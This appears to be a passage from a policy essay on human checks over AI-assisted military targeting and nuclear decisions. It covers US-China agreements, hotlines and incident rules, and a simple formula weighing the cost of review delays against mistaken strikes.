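Domestic rules don't reassure a rival who can't see whether anyone follows them. The statement that Biden and Xi made in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons addresses the fear of an automatic launch. It required very little of either government, because neither had announced a plan to give launch decisions to software. It has no means of verification and doesn't cover the warnings and advice that reach a leader before he decides.

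The United States had gone further on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. A joint promise in those words would cover much of the danger from decision support. It would be harder to negotiate because each side would want to know how the other processes its warnings, and the systems that do this are among the most closely guarded in either country.

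UN talks have concentrated on weapons. Governments have met for a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the UN wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security attributes the failure to agree on a ban partly to disagreement over what counts as a fully autonomous weapon. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in the military domain, which affirms that international law applies throughout the life of an AI system and asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The resolution is broad enough to include decision support, but it is not binding. It is useful mainly because governments describe their policies to one another.

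On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. They don't seem to have published what counts as an incident or who has to answer a call, and the channel's usefulness in a military crisis depends on both.

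Earlier hotlines have a mixed record. India apparently did not use its line promptly after the stray missile of 2022. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. A line between capitals also saves little time when the misunderstanding is at the border. In the example of the rockets that hit a border post, an explanation needed nine handovers and took 135 minutes. A direct line between the two corps headquarters would cut this to five handovers and 75 minutes, but the neighbour's commander would still have returned fire after ten minutes. To prevent that, he would also need an order to wait, and his government would have to accept the risk that the attack was real.

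Agreed rules of behaviour can work without a phone call between the two sides. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, American and Soviet warships followed rules on safe distances and signals, and their navies met every year to discuss violations. A similar agreement could require crewless boats to carry recognisable markings and keep away from crewed ships. Each side would then be less able to watch the other up close. These rules would not stop a ship from acting on a false intelligence report, because it would be following orders.

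### Whether restraint helps a faster enemy

Many officers would object that an enemy who skips these checks will strike first. If a Chinese staff could approve a strike on an American launcher in five minutes, and the American staff needed twenty to approve a strike on a Chinese one, the Americans might lose their launcher before they could fire it. Defenders of the checks reply that a mistaken strike also loses advantage, because it wastes a missile, leaves the real target intact, and may alienate an ally or end ceasefire talks. Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democrats made much the same argument in a letter to Hegseth that The New Republic quotes.

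Which argument is stronger depends mostly on how many targets escape during the check. Let w be the share of proposed targets that are wrong, c the share of those that a check catches, and e the share of real targets that get away in the meantime. If a successful strike is worth 1 and a wrong one does h in harm, the check pays when:

$$wch > (1-w)e, \qquad \text{or} \qquad h > \frac{(1-w)e}{wc}$$

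With 2 per cent of targets wrong and a check that catches 70 per cent of them, h must exceed 70 times e:

| Real targets that escape during the check | The check pays if a wrong strike does more harm than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 successful strikes do good |
| 5% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 35 |

For a building, hardly any real targets escape, so the check is worthwhile even if a wrong strike does less harm than a successful one does good. The objection is much stronger for mobile launchers, and a commander might reasonably accept a shorter check or ask for a faster one. The formula leaves out the reviewers' time, but if software cuts the time needed to prepare a file from 50 minutes to 5, staff can do a longer check and still finish sooner than before.

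The war with Iran gives the objection less support than its supporters expected. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets had been struck after one month. Almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. However, a slower campaign might have gone no better, and Iran was not a faster adversary. Against an opponent with software as quick as Maven, mobile launchers and air defences would probably make up more of the urgent targets, and waiting would do more harm.
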